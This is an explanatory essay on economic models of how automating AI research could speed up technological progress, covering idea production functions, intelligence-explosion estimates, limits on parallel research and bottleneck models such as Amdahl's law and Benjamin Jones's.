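The guess of a 20-fold speed-up is modest compared with the increase in research labor. AutomatedCorp's staff put in ten million researcher-years in one calendar year, against 4,000 at NormalCorp, which is 2,500 times as much before adjusting for quality. The guess also applies only to algorithms, the methods for building and running AI, while AI progress as a whole depends on the supply of chips as well.

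Each extra researcher adds less in a large group, so Greenblatt and Lifland make the step up in staff much bigger than the step down. If output scales with staff to the power of 0.7 in small groups and 0.3 in large ones, growing from 800 to 4,000 people multiplies output by 3.1, and growing from 4,000 to 200,000 multiplies it by 3.2. They are less sure how to treat other differences. People may need most of a week just to get started, which would make SlowCorp look worse than slowness alone would. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, who may matter more than anyone else, while AutomatedCorp gains mainly by raising everyone to the level of the best.

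A more serious objection is that companies have adjusted their staff and computing to each other. A wheat farm that lost 99% of its water would fail, but one that received a hundred times as much would hardly grow more wheat. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025, so there is nothing special about today's balance between staff and computing. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. These aliens would find a company of human researchers astonishingly fast, and could raise the same objections to it.

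A reader of the post answered in the comments that the number of experiments close to the largest scale might be a better measure than total computing, and that this number had not grown in the same way. Researchers could hardly have invented reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, because it was not capable enough to reason. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size, giving up roughly a thousandfold in training computation, which is equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms.

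Slowing down and speeding up also have unequal effects when part of the work takes a fixed time. In the invented laboratory, where growing cells takes up half of a 100-day study, a researcher 50 times slower than normal would need 2,550 days, more than 25 times as long, while one 50 times faster would still need 51 days. AI research is more flexible than cell culture, since researchers can make experiments smaller or stop them early. The thought experiment cannot show whether it is flexible enough to justify a factor of 20, because both the 10 and the 20 are guesses.

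### How fast the models of 2026 are

Current models write faster than people, though nowhere near 10,000 times as fast. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens a second in *GPT-6 Astra*. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the model writes some 2,100 words a minute, about 14 times as fast as a person who talks at 150 words a minute and about 50 times as fast as one who types at 40. The company's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives speeds of 55 to 69 tokens a second for that model.

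OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to both. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and can run another 2.5 times faster for double the price. Together, these speedups could bring it to about 200 tokens a second, roughly 60 times the speed of speech.

Models read faster than they write because they process input in parallel but generate output one token at a time. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra reads a question and starts to answer in about three seconds. Its context window holds a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 52 hours to read that much.

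AI companies have begun to compete on speed as well as ability. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* explains that an agent plans, acts, then checks and corrects its work in a series of calls to the model. Each call has to wait for the previous one, so the delays add up.

Customers can also pay for more thinking. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis gives the following scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding and science.

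| Effort setting | Minutes per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 19.2 | 57 |

Going from the low setting to medium roughly doubles the time and adds nine points, while going from medium to maximum nearly triples it again and adds five. In Artificial Analysis' comparison of settings for Claude Fable 5.1, the last increase in effort lengthens the wait before the model starts to answer from 76 seconds to 253 without improving its score, which goes from 50 to 49. At every setting, Fable 5.1 scores below the 52 that GPT-6 Astra reaches at medium effort. The tasks in these tests are limited in length, and extra time may help more on harder problems.

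The way a model uses its time matters too. It can follow one long line of reasoning, or make many short attempts and choose the most common answer. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that one long line did better for the same number of tokens. Each token passes through a fixed number of steps inside the model, so a model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a longer chain of dependent steps than one that gives a short answer.

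A better model can also finish sooner. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 65.7% and takes about 75 minutes. A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to undo, so part of the apparent gain in speed may come from better choices.

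## Growth models: how research effort becomes progress

However AI adds to research capacity, through faster thinking, better thinking or more copies, the effect on progress depends on how research effort turns into new ideas. Economists describe this with an *idea production function*, an equation for how fast technology grows with a given amount of research. A common form is

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β).

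A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity, and Ȧ/A is its growth rate. S is research effort, counted in researchers, and α is a scaling constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology grows when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because two teams unknowingly do the same work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make technology grow only about 32 times as fast.

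The exponent β describes how much harder research becomes as technology advances. Economists call this "fishing out", because people tend to find the easy ideas first. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve to about a fifth. If λ is 0.75, restoring the old growth rate then takes about nine times as many researchers.

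In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's equation, new knowledge is proportional to existing knowledge and to the number of scientists. This is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0. A constant number of researchers would then keep technology growing at the same rate forever, and twenty times as many would make it grow twenty times as fast.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort had grown roughly 20-fold since 1930 while technology kept advancing at about the same rate, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper for Forethought. Each researcher was therefore adding about a twentieth as much to growth as in 1930. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that research in computer hardware, agriculture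 and drug development has also needed much more labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

In the equation, technology grows at a constant rate only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

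Historical data pin down the ratio of λ to β better than either number alone. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The ratio is a little under a third in both cases, so both pairs of values fit the past about equally well, but they imply different effects from a sudden increase in research effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two attempts to estimate λ more directly. Charles Jones and John Williams found some evidence that it is above 0.5. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that about half of the apparent stepping on toes is really a decline in the average ability of researchers, because the most able people go into research first. Adding copies of an AI model would not lower average ability in this way, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI.

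Part of β may also reflect human limits. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* gives the burden of knowledge as one explanation for Bloom and colleagues' finding. AI systems that learn a field with little effort might escape that difficulty, though not the difficulty of running out of easy ideas. Chan and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. The resulting estimates therefore don't isolate the effect of more thinking.

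### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use this equation to argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years. The ten years start when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers together, which they expect within two decades. To estimate how fast AI research effort would then grow, they multiply two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. If all the extra capacity goes into running more copies, the number of copies grows 25-fold a year.

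The tenfold figure comes partly from falling prices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of the same ability. One result in their footnotes, from a simple board game, roughly supports this. Another, based on how developers balance a language model's size against its training data, implies that effective training compute must quadruple to halve the cost. In that case, a tenfold gain in effective training compute would make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year.

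They define a century of progress as what technology achieves in 100 years of growth at 1.25% a year, about a 3.5-fold rise. To fit this into ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year. Because λ is 0.75, a tenfold rise in the growth rate takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times.

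This calculation assumes that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day. If effort instead grows steadily, it has to end at more than 21.5 times its starting level, because the early years contribute little. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that effort would need to double about once a year, or rise roughly 1,000-fold over the decade.

The calculation so far treats research as thinking alone. To include laboratories and manual work, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs 30%, based on labour's share of research spending. If physical inputs did not grow at all, the initial jump in thinking would have to be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, followed by growth of 57% a year. The total increase in thinking would be about 7,400-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold.

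In their conservative scenario, supply still far exceeds this. A shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing, but algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles every year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in ten years. They calculate that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level in that time, the equivalent of more than 300 years of ordinary progress. In their aggressive scenario, in which AI also speeds up its own improvement, effort grows 100 trillion-fold.

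Later in the paper they give the lower figure as ten billion-fold, a thousand times the figure in their table. Growing fivefold a year for ten years gives a 9.8 million-fold increase, so the table is right. The scenario also assumes that a lack of electricity stops training from growing, yet the computing power for running models grows a thousandfold, which would also need a lot of electricity unless chips became far more efficient.

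### Which assumption carries the result

If research effort grows at a constant rate, the equation has an exact solution:

(A_end / A_start)^β = 1 + β · g · T · (F^λ − 1) / (λ · ln F).

Here g is the growth rate of technology at the start (0.0125), T is the number of years (10) and F is the factor by which research effort rises in that time. With F at 10 million, the right-hand side is about 4,400, so technology rises 33-fold. That would normally take 280 years, slightly less than MacAskill and Moorhouse found with their numerical method. The formula, adapted where necessary, gives the following results under different assumptions.

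| Assumption | Years of ordinary progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Conservative scenario (effort rises 10 million-fold) | 280 |
| Effort rises ten billion-fold | 440 |
| Effort rises 1,000-fold | 81 |
| Computing power for running models stops growing | 126 |
| Physical inputs to research stop growing | 171 |
| Halving running costs takes four times the training compute | 176 |
| Physical inputs stop growing and halving running costs takes four times the training compute | 103 |
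| λ = 0.5 and β = 1.6 | 219 |
| λ = 1 and β = 3.2 | 310 |
| Growth depends on the logarithm of effort, and ideas do not get harder | 70 |
| Growth depends on the logarithm of effort, and β = 2.4 | 38 |

In the conservative scenario, research capacity rises by seven orders of magnitude and progress speeds up about 28-fold on average. Large errors in the amount of AI effort have a limited effect on the result, because above 100,000-fold each further tenfold increase adds only about 50 years of progress. By the same formula, a century of progress would take a steady rise of about 2,700-fold, which is more than MacAskill and Moorhouse's 1,000-fold but far below 10 million-fold.

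The value of λ matters little too, provided that β changes with it to fit the same history. Whether λ stays the same as effort grows matters much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this in a footnote, crediting the point to the economist Phil Trammell. They let the growth rate rise with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. They set this alternative to match λ = 0.75 at the start. A 10 million-fold rise in effort then increases the growth rate from 1.5% to 19.6%, or 13-fold, by the end of the decade. The average increase over the ten years is about sevenfold, which gives 70 years of progress even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

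The logarithmic equation is more useful as a stress test than as a rival estimate. Extended backwards, it implies no progress once research effort falls below about a quarter of its starting level, yet technology advanced steadily in the mid-twentieth century with far fewer researchers than now. Returns could still flatten out later, even if they have followed the standard equation so far. Research effort has risen only 20-fold since 1930, which is too little to rule out flattening over a 10-million-fold rise.

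### When progress multiplies the researchers

In the century calculation, AI research effort grows at a fixed rate, whatever the researchers discover. But when the research is on AI itself, better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. Models of this case can therefore produce growth that keeps accelerating.

Such a workforce could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens for a day of research. If AI systems reached expert level and needed no more computing power than current ones, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

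Chan and colleagues use the same production function and assume that research effort rises in proportion to software quality, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*, is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *r* is less than 1, progress slows down.

For the economy as a whole, r is less than a third. Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

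Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster. A doubling takes about 4.5 months at the current pace. With this acceleration, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as now.

The same series of doublings takes only about 19 months in total, however many doublings it includes. In the model, software quality therefore becomes infinite about two months after progress reaches ten times its present speed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The model may describe the first few doublings well, but nothing in it shows when it stops working.

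A λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Computing power grew rapidly during the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to researchers may have come from that growth. If λ were 0.75 and β were lowered in proportion, r would be unchanged, but progress would take about two and a half years to become ten times as fast.

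The estimates of r are uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for the first two are compatible with progress that slows down. Progress could also be faster than the estimates imply. Most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. It may also be that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, in which case better models would add more than a count of them would indicate.

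### How many researchers can work at once

All these equations assume that, even with diminishing returns, technology can advance as fast as one likes if enough researchers work on it at the same time. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a robot factory, which would not become twice as productive in ten minutes however many engineers joined the staff. Somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and it would probably take several rounds of this to make much difference.

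A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can build a second factory and make twice as many robots. But doubling a laboratory's staff adds almost nothing if both halves write the same paper, because one copy of an idea is enough. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

Trammell calls the means of doing this *parallelization technology*. Examples would include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current methods can use at once. He thinks the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. This could change if AI makes that number grow much faster.

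The effect on growth depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates, though the acceleration takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it climb indefinitely.

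In Chan and colleagues' model, each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. If each doubling instead raised the number who can usefully work at once by only 80%, reaching that speed would take almost three years. At 65%, progress would stop accelerating, and below that it would slow down. A moderate shortfall in coordination could therefore prevent an explosion altogether.

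A ceiling on research effort lowers the century-in-a-decade estimate less, because the last several orders of magnitude of effort add relatively little progress even without a ceiling. If effort grows as in the conservative scenario but the world can never use more than 1,000 times the starting amount, the production function still gives about 120 years of progress in ten years. A ceiling of 100 times gives about 70 years of progress, and a ceiling of ten times gives about 30.

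Trammell gives two reasons why even AI research, which needs no cell cultures, has such limits. One is that training runs and experiments are partly serial, so only faster chips or better methods can shorten them. The other is that a company could not skip the research by trying every possible model. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, which is more than any conceivable storage could hold.

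The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers need plans that don't overlap, and they need to learn from each other's results and combine their work. Copies of a current model are poorly suited to this because they tend to have the same biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other.

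AI teams also have advantages over human ones. Copies can share what they know directly, and developers may eventually be able to make them more varied in their thinking than any group of people. AI models also wouldn't leave to found a competitor, as human researchers do. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the number who can work together. That number would still have a limit, and raising it would be a research problem like any other.

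Trammell does not predict that the ceiling will prevent an intelligence explosion, and he notes that AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent and choosing better experiments. He argues that forecasters also need to know how fast the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

### Feedback between fields

Models of a single field can also miss feedback between fields, which favours faster growth. Better AI software helps engineers design better chips, and those chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

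For example, suppose each advance in software or chips leads to another advance 0.6 times as large in the same field and one 0.5 times as large in the other. Either field alone would slow down, because each advance would be only 0.6 times as large as the one before. Together, the two fields would make 1.1 times as much progress in each round as in the previous one, so progress would speed up.

Davidson and colleagues include a second loop that runs through the economy. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

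The economic loop may be essential outside software. In an earlier review, Trammell and Korinek concluded that automating all production, so that machines could build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. In the new model, which Korinek co-wrote, partially automating many sectors could achieve what fully automating one might not.

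In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, having AI take over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In such models, a singularity is a point at which quantities such as output become infinite. That is impossible, so the result is best read as meaning that within six years, growth would be so fast that something missing from the model would have to limit it.

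Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks AI cannot yet do would not prevent this, provided automation advances fast enough. But Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest. The objection about dividing up research probably applies here too, since Trammell writes that no growth model in use so far has included such a limit.

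### How far the forecasts go beyond the data

All the dated forecasts apply relationships from a period of slow growth to one of very fast growth.

| Model | Data behind it | What it projects |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | The economy from 1930 to 2015, with research effort growing 4.3% a year | Research effort growing fivefold a year for ten years |
| Chan and colleagues | Progress and numbers of researchers in three subfields of AI | About a 500-fold improvement in software in 17 months |
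| Davidson and colleagues | Recent trends in AI progress | A singularity within six years |
| Trammell | None for the rate at which the ceiling rises | Three possible outcomes, without dates |

According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested models of this type against growth of a few percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario covers ten years, and research effort grows by more in the first two than it did between 1930 and 2015.

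The data for AI research are more directly relevant but cruder. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. A narrow definition of the subfield leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error distorts the estimate of r if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

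There is also no agreed way to measure software quality. Existing estimates of r track how much computing it takes to train a model to a given level, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run the trained model. Nobody knows whether research effort improves both at the same rate. If research cuts the computing needed to run models by less than it cuts the computing needed to train them, the workforce will grow more slowly than the growth model assumes, and r could fall below 1 even if every estimate of training progress is correct.

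## Bottleneck models: how unautomated tasks hold back the rest

Most growth models combine all research effort into a single number, so enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of anything else. Bottleneck models divide research into tasks that all have to be done, so a few slow tasks can hold back the rest.

Computer engineers use a simple version called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of a job's running time becomes m times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

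speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/m).

Suppose an analysis takes 100 hours, 90 for calculation and 10 for checking the data by hand. A computer ten times as fast cuts the calculation to 9 hours, so the whole job takes 19 hours and the speed-up is about 5.3. A computer a thousand times as fast cuts the calculation to about five minutes, but the checking still takes 10 hours, so the speed-up is only 9.9. An even faster computer would barely help, because the speed-up can't exceed 10 while the checking takes 10 hours. Halving the checking time at that point would nearly double the speed-up.

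A 100-fold speed-up is possible only if the calculation took at least 99 of the original 100 hours, and a 1,000-fold speed-up only if it took at least 99.9. In the invented laboratory, where cells need 50 of the 100 days, the largest possible speed-up is twofold.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones applies this reasoning to a laboratory or company that divides a fixed research budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. "Machines" here means everything except labour, including microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators as well as AI. The speed-up depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

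These models treat research progress as an average of the work done on each task. A number called θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks by determining which kind of average is used. Suppose two tasks are equally important, and the work done on each starts at 1 unit. If the work on one task then rises to a million units, progress rises to about 500,000 when θ is 1 (the ordinary average), to 1,000 when θ is 0 (the geometric mean), and to just under 2 when θ is −1 (the harmonic mean).

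Jones mostly uses θ = −1. His formula then becomes

speed-up = 1 / (s · g/√m + (1 − s) · h)².

Here s is the share of the budget that goes to machines today, and m is how many times as productive the machines become. The fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards is h, and g is the number of tasks machines do afterwards divided by the number they do today. (For other values of θ, the powers of a half and two become b and 1/b, where b = θ/(θ − 1).)

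Labour accounts for about two-thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets s at one third. If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, the first term disappears, h stays at 1, and the speed-up is 1/(2/3)², or 2.25. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5 for a third of the work. The speed-up is larger here because the laboratory no longer has to pay for machines and can hire 1.5 times as many people for the remaining tasks, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. This assumes that the extra staff can divide the work among themselves, which Trammell's limits on parallel research might prevent.

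But better AI will not improve every microscope and building. If AI does only half of today's machine tasks, infinitely good AI removes a sixth of today's costs, and the speed-up falls to 1/(5/6)², or 1.44.

Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also do 25% of what people do now, h is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4. If they do 90%, the ceiling is 225. Since the ceiling is S = 1/(2h/3)², a speed-up of S requires h = 1.5/√S. Machines must take over the remaining share of people's present tasks, 1 − h, which is about 53% for a tenfold speed-up, 85% for a hundredfold one and about 95% for a thousandfold one.

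Real machines have finite productivity. The last column of the following table shows how much more productive they would have to become for a tenfold speed-up, assuming, as Jones does, that they already do half of all research tasks.

| Share of today's human tasks taken over | Highest possible speed-up | Improvement in machines needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | Impossible |
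| 25% | 4 | Impossible |
| 50% | 9 | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 | 116-fold |
| 80% | 56 | 11-fold |
| 90% | 225 | 6.4-fold |
| 100% | No limit | 4.4-fold |

Automating 80% of human tasks instead of 60% helps a laboratory as much as making all its machines ten times better. Jones therefore concludes that a wide range of abilities matters more than exceptional skill in a few. He argues that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could not make progress ten times as fast, however many geniuses it had, if people still had to do more than half of their current research tasks. But range alone is not enough, since machines no better than today's would raise progress only 2.25-fold even if they took over every task.

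The high ceilings in the table assume that every machine improves, including those that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose instead that half of today's machine spending, a sixth of the total budget, goes on equipment and materials that AI cannot improve. That sixth remains a bottleneck even after AI has taken over all human work, and it limits the speed-up to 1/(1/6)², or 36-fold, which rules out a hundredfold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 78% of human tasks instead of 53%. These costs are small in pure mathematics and software but large in drug development and particle physics, so a single figure for all research would not be very informative.

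All these figures are for a fixed budget, and in the model doubling the budget doubles progress. They also describe the initial effect of better AI. If ideas get harder to find, the growth rate will then fall somewhat as technology advances.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The shares of human tasks that infinitely good machines would have to take over depend heavily on θ:

| θ | For 10 times | For 100 times | For 1,000 times |
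|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30% | 68% | 85% |
| −1 | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| −2 | 68% | 93% | 98.5% |
| No trade-off between tasks | 85% | 98.5% | 99.85% |

The last row matches the results of Amdahl's law applied to spending. At the other extreme, if θ is 0 or more, there is no ceiling, and enough progress on a few tasks can make up for a lack of progress on the others.

When MacAskill and Moorhouse added laboratories to their century-in-a-decade estimate, they combined thinking and physical inputs by a geometric mean, which sets no limit on how far more thinking alone can raise effective research effort. With a harmonic mean and the same weights (70% and 30%), more thinking without more laboratories could raise it at most 3.3-fold, and technology would grow at most about 2.5 times as fast. So whether their argument works if physical inputs stand still depends on the choice of average.

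The main statistical evidence comes from *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019), a study of how a team's success depends on its members in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means that a brilliant colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one. Jones has to assume that software is similarly limited in making up for a shortage of laboratory time, because the study only compared teams of people.

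He also points out that inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better, or learn about it millions of times faster, than before they had computers. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by similarly large factors. AlphaFold's success in predicting protein structures has not by itself made drug design much faster.

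These examples show that a vast improvement in one task need not transform a field, but they are weaker evidence about θ than Jones suggests. Cutting a task from a working lifetime to one minute makes it about five million times as fast. Even under a geometric mean, which has no ceiling, that would speed up research by only 17% if the task had a weight of 1%, though it would make research nearly five times as fast if the weight were 10%. The history of computing is therefore evidence for strong bottlenecks only if calculation was already a substantial part of economics when people did it by hand.

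The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Jones's paper, notes that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools create new tasks for them. Automation shares based on today's tasks can therefore understate how much work remains for people. If machines took over 80% of what physicists do today, physicists could still be doing more than 20% of the work in the field by then.

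### Weak links in the economy

A second set of bottlenecks then limits the gains from faster research in one field, because people need many kinds of goods and services. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". In medicine, for example, people would still die of heart disease or dementia if every cancer were cured, so a large rise in life expectancy requires progress against many diseases.

Economists call the tasks that limit output *weak links*. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy around them. It measures bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. Since θ = 1 − 1/σ, Benjamin Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Charles Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, which means stronger bottlenecks.

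Business spending on computing suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of income that goes to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

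When σ is below 1, making a set of tasks infinitely productive raises output by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is now the share of the economy's income that those tasks earn. Software earns about 2%, so infinitely good software would raise gross domestic product by just under 1%. Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate that people doing cognitive work earn about a third of all income. Infinite productivity at all such work would raise output by a little under 20%.

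That second figure leaves out what the replaced workers do next. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if everyone who had worked at a computer stopped working. If they could move to the remaining tasks without losing productivity, output could rise by up to nearly 80%. The true figure would lie somewhere in between, because a tax lawyer, for example, would need time to retrain as an electrician.

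In a paper they label preliminary, Jones and Tonetti conclude that automating new tasks has contributed far more to growth than improving the machines that do tasks already automated. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, even though its existing machines would have kept improving. The calculation depends on how many tasks businesses automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's research tool to go through lists of tasks. If the true rate was half as high, their lower bound on the annual advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

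Their simulations of the future include the automation of research itself. If AI continues the pattern of the past 75 years, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

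Under the same formula, output rises about 3.6-fold if people must always do 5% of tasks and the other 95% become infinitely productive. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Charles Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That division of labour is already changing in AI research, where Claude Mythos Preview has done better than people at choosing the next step.

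### Ways around a bottleneck

The most direct reply is that AI will take over the remaining tasks as well. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments for and against very fast growth, notes that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. This also follows from the bottleneck models. With θ at −1, each halving of the work left to people quadruples the ceiling, so automating 95% of human tasks instead of 90% raises it from 225 to 900. A field could see modest gains for years while AI takes over most of the work, then speed up abruptly near the end. The review considers slow automation one of the better objections to explosive growth, but concludes that it is unlikely to prevent such growth.

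The remaining human tasks in AI research may be disappearing quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of tasks AI can do from how much work it does per chip, or its efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks limit progress. If only the share grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Acceleration sustains itself only if the return on research exceeds 1 for both. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency, based on studies of algorithms. The ranges for both estimates extend well below 1, and acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them, so in this model the remaining human tasks are usually not the main obstacle.

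Where experiments remain scarce, researchers can choose them better. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's paper that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing their results. The gain depends on how many experiments are wasted today. If only one in 20 gives a useful result, perfect choice would produce 20 times as many useful results from the same equipment, but it would only double them if half already do. An experiment can also be designed to answer several questions, which would raise both figures, but some failures are unavoidable because nobody can know the result in advance.

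Simulation can replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it for fields including materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body, and add that AI could reuse data from old experiments. Amdahl's law applies here too. If experiments take up all the time and simulation replaces nine in ten of them, progress can become at most ten times as fast until someone finds a way to replace the rest. Those may be the hardest to replace, because researchers need real results to check whether a simulation is right.

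They also expect companies to respond by building more laboratories, first by moving people into experimental work and later by using robots. Benjamin Jones's ceilings leave this out because he holds the budget fixed. More equipment helps when experiments can run side by side, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any single experiment.

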